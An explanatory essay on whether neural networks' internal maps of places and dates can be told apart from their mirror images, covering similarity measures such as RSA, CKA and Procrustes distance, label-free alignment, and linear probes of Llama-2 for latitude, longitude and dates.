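# Telling a neural network's map from its mirror image: decoding with real coordinates, landmarks and steering

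## What does it mean that a network's map could be its own mirror image?

Researchers have reported that some neural networks contain maps. When such a network processes the names of cities, its internal states for those names are reportedly arranged like the cities themselves, with neighbours close together and distant cities far apart. Similar reports exist for dates. These reports rest on comparing the internal arrangement with the real one, and many of the usual comparisons give the same result for a map and its mirror image, in which east and west are swapped. A good match on such a comparison therefore doesn't show what ties one side of the internal arrangement to the real east.

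### Activations, maps and correspondences

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each input. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) examined Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. The length of an activation ranges from 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model to 8,192 in the largest. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The activations for "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea" at a given layer are two points in that space, and the ordinary distance formula gives the distance between them.

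An internal map is a set of activations whose arrangement resembles the arrangement of places, directions or dates. Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 place names from around the world through Llama-2 and kept the activation at the end of each name. They then trained a probe, a small model that predicts latitude and longitude from activations. Its predictions for names it had not been trained on formed a recognisable map of the world. The term "internal map" refers only to the arrangement and does not imply that the network uses it to represent the places.

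Philosophers have a more general notion called structural correspondence, in which internal states are paired with things in the world so that relations among the states match relations among the things. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates it with a well-known case from the mammalian hippocampus. Each place cell there is most active when the animal is in one particular location. Pairing each cell with its location gives a structural correspondence, because cells with adjacent locations have strongly excitatory connections. Connection strength and spatial adjacency are different relations, but a structural correspondence only requires that they follow the same pattern.

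Correspondences of this sort are easy to find. Williams imagines distances in the activity of a frog's brain that happen to match the distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy, and nobody would conclude that the frog is thinking about the asteroids. Mirror images make such matches even easier to find, because any arrangement that matches all the distances in a region also matches those in the region's reflection.

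### Two triangles

Three landmarks lie on flat ground, with coordinates in kilometres east and north: A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (1, 3). Pythagoras's theorem gives the distances AB = 4, AC = √(1² + 3²) = √10 and BC = √(3² + 3²) = √18. Suppose a network has three activations at exactly these distances from one another, and a researcher already knows which activation goes with which landmark.

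Now move C to (1, −3), south of the line AB. The north–south difference enters the formula only as a square, and (−3)² equals 3², so all three distances stay as they were. The activations fit the new triangle exactly as well as the old one. What does change is the signed area,

½ [(x_B − x_A)(y_C − y_A) − (x_C − x_A)(y_B − y_A)],

which is ½(4 × 3 − 1 × 0) = +6 for the original triangle and −6 for the reflected one. The sign is positive when the route from A to B to C runs anticlockwise and negative when it runs clockwise.

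This is orientation ambiguity. The researcher knows which state goes with which place, but not which internal direction goes with north (or, in other cases, with east, left or later). *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues, 2015) shows that rotations, reflections and shifts preserve every distance in a set of points, so no procedure that starts from distances alone can recover the absolute orientation, however many landmarks there are. On paper, rotations and shifts are easier to correct than reflections, because one can slide and turn a map on a table until it fits, whereas a mirrored map must be turned over. An activation space of several thousand dimensions has ample room to turn the map over, so a flat triangle and its reflection are the same figure in two positions there. "Clockwise" has no meaning for the triangle's three activations until someone chooses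 which side of their plane to look from.

The second triangle has C at (2, 3). AB is still 4, but AC and BC are now both √(2² + 3²) = √13, so swapping A and B leaves every distance unchanged. A rearrangement of a domain's members that leaves every relation under study unchanged is a symmetry of the domain. The triangle with sides 4, √10 and √18 has no such symmetry, because its sides all differ.

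The difference appears when the researcher loses the list of which activation belongs to which landmark. With the unequal triangle, the researcher can restore the list from the distances. The activation at distances 4 and √10 from the other two belongs to A, the one at 4 and √18 to B, and the one at √10 and √18 to C. With C at (2, 3), the activation at √13 from both of the others must belong to C, but the remaining two can be swapped, so two pairings fit the distances perfectly. This is matching ambiguity, in which a symmetry of the domain leaves more than one way to match states to places.

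Both cases involve reflection, which is probably why people confuse them. Reflecting the unequal triangle in the line AB produces a different figure, and each name moves with its point. Reflecting the triangle with two equal sides in the vertical line through C lays the figure exactly on top of itself, with only the names A and B swapped. More data of the same sort helps only with the second triangle. Adding a landmark D at (5, 0) to that triangle, which has C at (2, 3), makes A and B distinguishable, because D is 5 kilometres from A and 1 from B. A researcher could add a thousand landmarks to the unequal triangle, and reflecting them all in the line AB would still leave every distance unchanged.

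### Matching in practice

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) deliberately set up a matching problem, with theories of consciousness in mind. Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, shuffled the ten output neurons of each, and tried to work out which neuron belonged to which digit using only the similarities among the neurons' connection weights. The method compared all 3,628,800 possible orderings with a reference pattern averaged over five networks whose ordering was known. For networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, the best-fitting ordering was right every time. For networks with ordinary training, the method placed only 38% of the neurons correctly, against 10% by chance. Both kinds of network classified digits about equally well.

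When Lässig cut the dropout networks down to two output neurons, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, because swapping two points doesn't change the distance between them. The 38% result has a different cause. In the ordinary networks, even where the true ordering fitted best, it beat many wrong ones by only a small margin. So a domain with no exact symmetry can still be close enough to symmetric for noise to spoil the matching.

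Lässig also shuffled the input neurons, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, and trained a decoder to predict how far each pixel lies from the centre. The decoder explained up to 84% of the variation in distance. But the fifth pixel from the left edge of a row is as far from the centre as the fifth from the right edge, so even perfect predictions would not have shown which side of the image was left and which was right.

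The colour study *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) compared how similar people find various colours with the similarities that language models such as GPT-4 gave, and it did so in two ways. The first was a conventional correlation, which needs to be told which colour in one set goes with which in the other. The second used an algorithm that had to find this pairing itself, and the score was the share of colours it matched correctly. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find the right pairing. If a network's activations copied the triangle with C at (2, 3), the correlation would be perfect, but the algorithm could only guess which point was A and which was B.

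### Real cities

Like the unequal triangle, a set of real cities has no exact symmetry, because a symmetry requires exact ties among the distances, as Boutin and Kemper (2004) prove for four or more points in the plane in *On Reconstructing n-Point Configurations from the Distribution of Distances or Areas*. Dokmanić and colleagues give a table of train times between five Swiss cities, from 33 minutes between Lausanne and Geneva to 158 between Geneva and Zürich. All ten times differ, even though they are in whole minutes. Any reshuffling of the cities that left the table unchanged would therefore have to send each pair to itself, since no other pair has the same time. Lausanne is the only city in both the 33-minute pair and the 128-minute pair, so it would have to stay in place, and the same reasoning holds for the other four.

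Boutin and Kemper show that for most sets of points, even a list of distances that doesn't record which pair each one belongs to fixes the shape up to rotation, reflection and shift. Exceptions are rare, but Boutin and Kemper draw two four-point figures that have different shapes and identical lists.

Distances can fix which point is which city without determining which side of the map is east. Dokmanić and colleagues rebuilt the layout of the Swiss cities from train times alone, then had to rotate the result to match the actual map. The worked example in R Documentation's *cmdscale*, the manual page for a routine in the statistics language R that turns distances into coordinates, does the same for European cities and also needs a reflection. The code reverses the sign of the second coordinate, with the comment "reflect so North is at the top", which relies on knowledge of where north is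 that the table of distances doesn't contain.

Arguments about "world models" go wrong when they confuse two questions: which internal state stands for which city, and whether the map is mirrored. Reflection preserves distances, but it doesn't follow that a network's internal relations can't distinguish a state for Geneva from one for Zürich, because the Swiss table singles out every city. That conclusion would require a symmetry of the domain, or something close to one. Pairing activations with cities without any labels also doesn't show that the network's map has an east and a west, because the unequal triangle allows only one pairing and still has a mirror image. Showing that would require evidence about direction.

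People use the term "world model" loosely, which makes such slips easier. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. They propose that a network contains a world model when a simple function, such as a linear one, converts its internal states into a simplified image of the world. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner and its position on a floor plan. This definition clearly helps, but it doesn't distinguish a map from its mirror image. Reversing the sign of one coordinate is a linear operation, so if one linear function produces the floor plan, another produces its mirror image.

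### Timelines

In one dimension, the mirror image is a reversal. If a line with events at 1950, 1960 and 1990 is reversed, the 1960 event still lies between the other two, and the gaps are still 10, 30 and 40 years. Reversal preserves betweenness because whatever lies between a and c also lies between c and a, which is the first axiom in *betweeness*, an entry in the online mathematics reference nLab. In *The anisotropy of time*, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum (1973) points out that if betweenness is all that orders the states of the world, the line has two opposite senses. Hans Reichenbach, whose account of time is the subject of *As Time Goes By*, likewise separated the order of time, a system of betweenness relations, from its direction.

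The ambiguity a reversed timeline produces depends on what the researcher compares. If the events date from 1950, 1960 and 1990, comparing the gaps between them identifies all three, because each event has a different pair of gaps. The 1950 event, for example, is 10 and 40 years from the others. Only the direction from earlier to later stays open. If the researcher compares only which event lies between the other two, the events of 1950 and 1990 can change places with no effect. This symmetry, which is absent when gaps are compared, makes the matching of points to events ambiguous too.

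### Anchors

To tell an internal map from its mirror image, a researcher needs an anchor, something outside the map that ties a state or a direction to a particular place, direction or time. Anchors can be labels, landmarks or actions. Labels are real coordinates or dates, such as the longitude of Geneva, which the researcher supplies alongside the activations. Landmarks are places whose known positions break a symmetry, as D did for A and B. Actions are what the system does in the world. The researcher changes an input, or changes an activation directly (steering), and observes which way the system turns. For example, *Knocked Off Course* (2026) reversed the side of an uncommanded rotation in the images given to robot-navigation models and counted how often a model turned against the rotation in both versions.

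## Why do common similarity measures give a map and its mirror image the same score?

Researchers often compare an internal map with a real one, or two networks' internal maps with each other, using a single number. Three popular measures, representational similarity analysis (RSA), centred kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance, give exactly the same number when a mirror image replaces the original map. This happens because the designers wanted scores that ignore how a network happens to rotate its activation space, and the mathematical definition they use for such rotations also includes reflections.

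### The three measures

Let X be a table of activations with one row per item (for example, one per city) and one column per neuron. Let Y be a second table with the same items in the same order, containing either another network's activations or real coordinates. Subtracting each column's mean before comparing the tables removes any shift of the whole arrangement.

A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QQᵀ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Replacing X by XQ moves the points but keeps the distances between them. The determinant of Q is either +1, which makes Q a rotation, or −1, which means it involves a reflection. The simplest reflection reverses the sign of one column of X. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, state that orthogonal transformations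 include reflections. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, describe Procrustes distance as a minimum "over rotations", but their formula minimizes over all orthogonal matrices, including reflections.

RSA lists the distances between all pairs of items in X, does the same for Y, and correlates the two lists. In the notation of Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, slightly simplified, it is

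RSA(X, Y) = ρ( d(xᵢ, xⱼ), d(yᵢ, yⱼ) ), taken over all pairs i < j,

where xᵢ is row i of X and ρ is usually Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the distances. With ordinary straight-line distance,

‖xᵢQ − xⱼQ‖² = (xᵢ − xⱼ) QQᵀ (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖².

Every distance on the list stays the same, and so does the correlation. The derivation uses QQᵀ = I but not the determinant of Q, so it holds for reflections as well as rotations.

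Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. Its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where the norm ‖·‖ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. X affects this score only through XXᵀ, the table of dot products between items, because ‖YᵀX‖² is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and ‖XᵀX‖ = ‖XXᵀ‖. And

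(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

Procrustes distance fits one arrangement onto the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XR − Y‖, over all orthogonal matrices R.

Replacing X with XQ gives min ‖XQR − Y‖. As R ranges over all orthogonal matrices, so does S = QR, so this is the same minimum, min ‖XS − Y‖.

There are good reasons for a score to ignore rotations and reflections. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, and reordering them is an orthogonal transformation. If the next layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W, then replacing X with XQ and W with QᵀW, for any orthogonal matrix Q, gives the same result, because XQQᵀW = XW. Kornblith and colleagues add that when the initial random weights favour no direction, training is just as likely to produce a rotated version of a solution as the original. A score that penalised such differences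 would mostly measure chance outcomes of training.

Some measures, such as the older canonical correlation analysis (CCA), give the same score after any invertible linear transformation, even one that stretches the arrangement. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure is useless once the layer has at least as many neurons as there are items, because it then gives every arrangement the same score (barring degenerate ones). A few measures are more sensitive. In their comparison, the score from a variant called projection-weighted CCA can change under rotation, since it gives weight to individual neurons. But the weights use the absolute values of the neurons' contributions, so the score stays the same when the arrangement is mirrored by reversing the sign of one neuron throughout.

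### Turning the map over

One fix that works in principle is to restrict Procrustes distance to proper rotations, those with determinant +1. For example, the triangle with A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (1, 3) can't be slid and turned onto its reflection, so the rotation-only distance between them is greater than zero.

Now put the same triangle in three dimensions, with a third coordinate of 0 for every point, and rotate it about the line AB. A and B stay where they are, and after a turn through an angle θ, C is at (1, 3 cos θ, 3 sin θ). Its distance from A is

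√(1 + 9 cos²θ + 9 sin²θ) = √10

at every stage, and its distance from B stays at √18. After a quarter turn, C stands directly above the line at (1, 0, 3). After a half turn it lies at (1, −3, 0), which is its mirror image. The half turn reverses the signs of the second and third coordinates, and two reversals give a determinant of (−1) × (−1) = +1. It is a proper rotation, so the rotation-only distance between the flat triangle and its reflection is now zero.

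The same trick works for any number of cities and for noisy activations. Suppose Y holds the real east and north coordinates, followed by columns of zeros to make it as wide as X, and suppose the best fit R is a reflection. Let F be the matrix that reverses the sign of the third column. That column of Y is all zeros, so YF = Y, and

‖XRF − Y‖ = ‖XRF − YF‖ = ‖(XR − Y)F‖ = ‖XR − Y‖.

RF fits exactly as well as R and has determinant +1, so banning reflections doesn't change the score when a researcher compares a flat map with activations of three or more dimensions. The same is true of a globe when the activations have four or more dimensions, because rotating a globe through a fourth dimension can turn it into its mirror image. When both tables fill every available dimension, as two networks' noisy activations might, the ban can change the score slightly, but the change reflects the handedness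 of the whole cloud of activations, which doesn't show where east is.

A flat map in a larger space has a handedness once we choose two directions and fix their order. Let u = (1, 0, 0) be east and v = (0, 1, 0) be north. Measuring the original triangle along u and then v gives its flat coordinates and a signed area of +6. Swapping the order or reversing one of the directions gives −6 for the same three points. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance don't use an ordered pair of directions, so they can't compute a sign.

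### What a high score does establish

These measures are still informative about pairing. They take it as given that row 17 of X and row 17 of Y concern the same city, and in an asymmetric domain a mistake in the pairing usually costs something. For the triangle above, the distances AB, AC and BC are 4, √10 and √18. If a researcher accidentally exchanges the activations for A and B, the distances on the network's side become 4, √18 and √10. The middle one keeps its rank and the other two swap, which takes the Spearman correlation from +1 to −1. (Three distances make a crude test, and with many cities a single swap would do far less damage.)

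In a symmetric domain, such as the triangle with C at (2, 3), some wrong pairings of activations with points don't lower the score. Eight compass directions spaced 45 degrees apart have 16 symmetries, made up of eight rotations and eight reflections. If eight activations formed a regular octagon, 16 of the 40,320 ways to pair them with the directions would therefore get a perfect score.

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) is an early example of a paired comparison, on colour words. It used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models from before the chatbot era. The colours were represented in CIELAB, a space with three coordinates in which distance roughly tracks how different two colours look to people. Names that 51 people had given to 330 colour chips linked 18 colour terms to regions of CIELAB. The researchers compared distances between the models'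 representations of the terms with distances between the colours, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of comparisons that come out in the same order on both sides minus the share that come out in the opposite order.

The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, but not after the researchers shuffled which term went with which colour. The models had therefore picked up something about which colours resemble which, apparently from text alone. But one of CIELAB's coordinates runs from green to red, and reversing it would leave every distance, and hence τ, unchanged.

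### Finding the pairing without labels

Other methods don't take the pairing as given. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment starts with two tables of distances, D and D′, and looks for a matching Γ, where Γᵢₖ is the weight with which item i of the first set goes with item k of the second. It chooses the Γ that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ, summed over all i, j, k and l.

A matching is good if, whenever it sends i to k and j to l, the distance from i to j is close to the distance from k to l. The search for a good matching can get stuck in a poor solution. In their study of human and machine colour similarity, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) ran the search 500 times from different starting points and settings and kept the best result.

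They used similarity ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision, who had compared 93 colours in pairs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same colours from their web colour codes. The researchers also included two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB (another name for CIELAB), and people with red-green colour blindness. Guessing would correctly match about 1% of the colours.

| Compared with people of typical colour vision | Correlation with pairing given | Colours matched without labels |
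|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 and LAB have similar correlations but very different matching rates. A correlation of 0.7 can come from getting the broad groups right (reds near reds, blues near blues) without the finer detail needed to identify each colour. GPT-3.5 seems to be an intermediate case, since its wrong matches tended to be between similar colours. The 2021 study used LAB as its standard for human perception, but here LAB's distances were too unlike people's judgements to support a match.

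GPT-4's 91.4% is strong evidence about pairing, but the algorithm used only distances, so it would have matched a mirrored set of ratings just as well. Kawakita and colleagues needed a further Procrustes-type fitting step to overlay the two arrangements.

An exact symmetry also leaves the pairing open in an example from neuroscience. Head-direction cells are neurons that fire most when an animal faces a particular way, and together their activity traces out a ring. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* found this ring in recordings from mice, both awake and in REM sleep, without using any record of where the mice were facing. Each point on the ring can then serve as an estimate of an angle. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* calls this estimate "virtual" head direction and reports that, in waking animals, it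 gave cells the same tuning (firing rate at each angle) as the measured direction did.

A ring has no starting point and no preferred direction. If φ is a good angular coordinate for it, so are φ + c and c − φ for any constant c. The ring alone therefore doesn't determine the offset or direction, and somebody who knows the real angle has to choose them before comparing the decoded angle with it. The comparison's success shows that one choice fits the whole recording, which is a substantial finding about how the cells work together.

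In living animals, the senses normally determine how the internal map corresponds to the world. *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding* reports that when animals could neither see nor smell, the activity of their head direction cells still lay on a ring and the cells kept their timing relative to one another, but the position on the ring no longer followed the actual direction of the head. An analysis of the activity's shape alone would have found little wrong.

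### Recent criticism

Work from 2026 criticizes similarity measures, mostly for reasons unrelated to reflection. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that raw scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. For CKA, the score expected between unrelated activations grows roughly with the number of neurons divided by the number of items. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers inflates the score further, since two 32-layer networks have 1,024 pairs that could match by chance. To correct for this, they shuffle the rows of one table many times and count only the part of the score that exceeds what shuffling produces.

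The hypothesis in the paper's title is that networks grow more alike as they get larger, whether they handle text or images. After the correction, most of the evidence for this from measures of overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about which items are near each other remained. Such a correction makes claims about pairing much safer, but it can't help with orientation, because reflecting the activations changes neither the real scores nor the shuffled ones.

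Khaous and Wisniewski studied how the choice of items affects the score. They used vowels, whose positions on a plane are known independently from two resonances of the vocal tract. Across fifteen languages, trained speech models reproduced this plane better than simple acoustic features did, by 0.0545 on the RSA scale. Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed this advantage by 0.146 on average, whereas going from five vowels to 28 changed it by only 0.005. For a map of cities, this suggests treating a single score from one hand-picked list of capitals with some suspicion, even if the list is long.

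The measures also give different results from one another. Klabunde and colleagues compared eleven language models of about seven billion parameters each, using four measures that all ignore orthogonal transformations. The average correlation between the patterns that the four measures produced was 0.65 on a programming test and only 0.35 on a test of commonsense reasoning.

A high score also doesn't mean that two networks are organised in the same way inside. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and pushed the neurons in some of them to specialise in single digits. RSA was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the specialised ones, and CKA was 0.976 for both. A Gromov–Wasserstein comparison, with neurons rather than images as its points, gave 0.958 for the ordinary networks and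 0.502 for the specialised ones. It detects differences in how neurons divide the work that RSA and CKA miss, but it also uses only distances.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino object that the standard measures depend on how a surface sits in activation space, not on distances along it. Procrustes distance and CKA give a low similarity between a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up, although distances along the two are the same. The replacement Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino propose compares distances along the surface, using the matrix JᵀJ to record how a small step in the input stretches into a step in the activations. Here J holds the rates of change of the activations with respect to the input. Applying an orthogonal Q to the activations leaves the matrix unchanged, since JᵀQᵀQJ = JᵀJ, and they present this invariance as something any similarity measure should have.

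Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that whether two sets of activations count as similar depends on what the system reading them can do. One method they analyse is stitching, in which researchers feed one network's activations into the later layers of another through a small trained adapter. If the adapter can apply any orthogonal matrix, it can undo a reflection, so a mirrored map will work as well as the original. Without an adapter, later layers that treat a rise along one direction as "further east" would place Lisbon east of Berlin when given the mirrored map.

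## What does decoding real latitude, longitude or dates establish?

Unlike RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance, a probe trained on real coordinates uses labels that define east and north. The researcher supplies signed numbers, such as 9 degrees west for Lisbon and 13 degrees east for Berlin, and a prediction with the sign reversed counts as an error. Researchers have since repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 study on other models and disputed how much the decoded map contains beyond a list of countries.

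### The linear probe

Let A be the table of activations, with one row per place, and let Y hold the real latitude and longitude of each place in two columns. The probe is a two-column table of weights W, and it predicts Y as the product AW. The predicted longitude of a place is a weighted sum of the numbers in its activation. This sum measures how far the activation lies along one fixed direction, which serves as the probe's east.

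Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights by ridge regression:

Ŵ = argmin ( ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² ) = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY.

The first term adds up the squared errors. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Without it, a probe with 8,192 weights per coordinate could fit quirks of the training names that other names don't share. They chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training place with a probe fitted to all the others and keeps the λ that gives the smallest error.

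The test uses places that played no part in the fitting, about a fifth of the total. For each coordinate, the score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the real value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average real value. A perfect probe scores 1. Giving the average every time scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

Suppose a probe predicts every longitude perfectly, and we then reflect its predictions about the mean longitude, ȳ. The error for a place at longitude y becomes 2(y − ȳ), so the squared errors add up to four times the total sum of squares. R² falls from 1 to −3, while the RSA score doesn't change. R² therefore does penalise a mirrored map, but the probe learned which way was east from the researcher's labels.

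### Six datasets

An earlier study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), also fitted linear probes to predict the coordinates of cities and countries. It presented this as a test of whether the models' representations had the same structure as the physical world. The study found only limited geographic information in the models, the largest of which had 345 million parameters.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and models from the open Pythia family with 160 million to 6.9 billion. They built three datasets of places and three of dates. For the world dataset, they took places from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and dropped any whose article had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. The date datasets covered historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000; songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020; and *New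 York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

| Dataset | Items | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Artworks (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

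Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, and the researchers suspected this was because it was trained on 2 trillion tokens (word fragments), compared with Pythia's 300 billion. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably lowered accuracy.

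A small neural network with 256 hidden units, used as the probe instead, can combine activations in ways a weighted sum can't. On world places it raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score only from 0.911 to 0.926, and on New York City it did worse than the linear probe. So latitude and longitude seem to correspond roughly to straight directions in activation space, at least on the scale of the world.

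### Countries without a map

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised an awkward possibility. Suppose the network has a separate direction for each country, with the activation for "Lyon" extending one unit along the France direction and zero along the others. Call these directions f_France, f_Japan and so on, and let them be perpendicular. A probe can then use the latitude direction

w = lat_France · f_France + lat_Japan · f_Japan + …,

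where lat_France is the average latitude of French places. Every French place gets the latitude of the middle of France. The predictions form a recognisable world map, but the network itself has stored only which country each place is in. The positions of the countries relative to one another came from the labels.

A high R² can't rule out the possibility that a probe is decoding only which country each place is in. Barenholtz (2026, *World Properties without World Models*) calculated the R² of a predictor that knows each place's true country and always answers with that country's average position. It was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any Llama-2 model. Countries are small compared with the world, so knowing the country accounts for nearly all the variation in position.

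Gurnee and Tegmark tried to separate the two explanations by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. If the network stored only country membership, training data without Portugal would contain no evidence about the Portugal direction. The ridge penalty would then give that direction a weight of zero, and a probe with a constant term would put every Portuguese place near the average position of the training data.

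The score for this test is the proximity error. For Lisbon, this is the share of places whose predicted positions lie closer to the real Lisbon than Lisbon's own predicted position does. Random predictions score 0.5, and lower is better. The test was repeated with states, boroughs and periods, and the table gives the averages for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Dataset | Block left out | Error with block in training | Error with block left out |
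|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Artworks | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

For world places, the error more than doubled but stayed far below chance, which is hard to explain by country membership alone. For New York, the error was close to chance. The error for dates barely rose, but most of the missing centuries and decades have labelled ones on both sides, which makes them easier to fill in than a country on the edge of a map.

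A similar worry applies to kinds of place. The network might have one direction for the latitude of cities and an unrelated one for the latitude of lakes, which the probe adds together. Leaving out an entire kind of place raised the 70-billion-parameter model's world error only from 0.113 to 0.147. Leaving out a kind of artwork, such as books or films, raised the error more, from 0.159 to 0.271. But the order of the predicted dates stayed largely correct, so the predictions for the missing kind were probably off by a constant amount.

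In their remaining check, the researchers reduced the number of weights by fitting probes to only the first few principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) instead of to thousands of neurons. As they added components, the rank correlation between predicted and real coordinates rose much faster than R². Rank correlation depends only on order, so a few components were enough to rank places roughly from south to north, but predicting the degrees accurately took many more. They took this as a sign that position is a prominent feature of the activations, but in units other than degrees.

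A result for word embeddings offers one possible reason. A word embedding gives each word a fixed list of numbers, learned from which words appear near each other. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume that how often two years appear together depends only on the gap between them. They prove that the principal components of the years' embeddings are then waves along the timeline, ordered from slowest to fastest. The slow waves give a rough position, and each faster wave makes the decoded year more precise. Llama-2's internal timeline may work similarly, but the theory covers only word embeddings.

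### The right direction but the wrong place

The study's predictions for the missing countries are its most informative result for the mirror problem. Gurnee and Tegmark compared each country's real centre with the centre of its predicted places. The predicted centre tended to lie in the correct direction but at the wrong absolute position. They took this as weak evidence that the network has learned features of location and that the probe memorises the conversion from the model's coordinates to human ones.

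Suppose a researcher fits a probe to places in every country except Portugal. The labels for the other countries determine which directions in activation space the probe uses for east and north. If the probe then puts Portuguese places in the west, the same east–west direction that works for Poland and Japan also works for a country that contributed no labels. This wouldn't happen if the network represented each country in an unrelated way, because Japan's position would give no information about a separate Portugal direction.

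A probe can have east and west the right way round and still convert to degrees incorrectly, either by using the wrong number of degrees per unit along the internal direction or by putting zero in the wrong place. These errors make the absolute positions wrong but don't mirror the map.

The comparison used the centres of countries, so it tests where Portugal is placed relative to other countries, but not whether Porto is placed north of Lisbon. Gurnee and Tegmark also conceded that membership features might form a hierarchy that doesn't follow national borders. If the network has a feature for southern Europe, the decoder can learn a position for that feature from labels in Spain and Italy, then apply it to Portugal. This would place Portugal in roughly the right direction even if the network had no continuous internal map.

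Larger gaps test this objection, because leaving out a whole continent removes the neighbours too. Barenholtz did so with Llama-2-7B, Pythia-2.8B and several kinds of word embedding. Every one of them scored below zero over the five continents, and Llama-2-7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, against 0.89 for both when the missing places were a random sample. A negative R² could in principle come from correct directions and wrong distances. But with the Americas missing, Llama-2-7B's median longitude error was 152 degrees. Starting from 90 degrees west, an error of that size most likely means a prediction of about 62 degrees east, in the longitudes of Asia. With Oceania missing, the error was 148 degrees, which would put Sydney almost due south of London. (English place names may be partly to blame.)

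At least in this model, one orientation carries over to countries whose neighbours are in the training data, but not to continents. Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, and a larger one might do better.

The timeline held up somewhat better. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods of equal size and left each out of the fitting in turn. Llama-2-7B's median error was between 97 and 133 years for the three middle periods, against 138 to 210 for the word embeddings. Its error rose to 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest. The direction from earlier to later evidently still applies within a gap in the middle, but a probe predicts poorly outside the range of dates it was fitted to.

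### Inside countries

A network with a real map should also arrange places correctly within countries. Barenholtz closely reproduced the published scores for Llama-2-7B, then subtracted each country's average from both the real and the predicted coordinates and correlated what was left. The correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings. Llama-2-7B therefore has some information about position within countries, but this information contributes very little to its high R². When Barenholtz discarded all detail within countries by replacing each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude.

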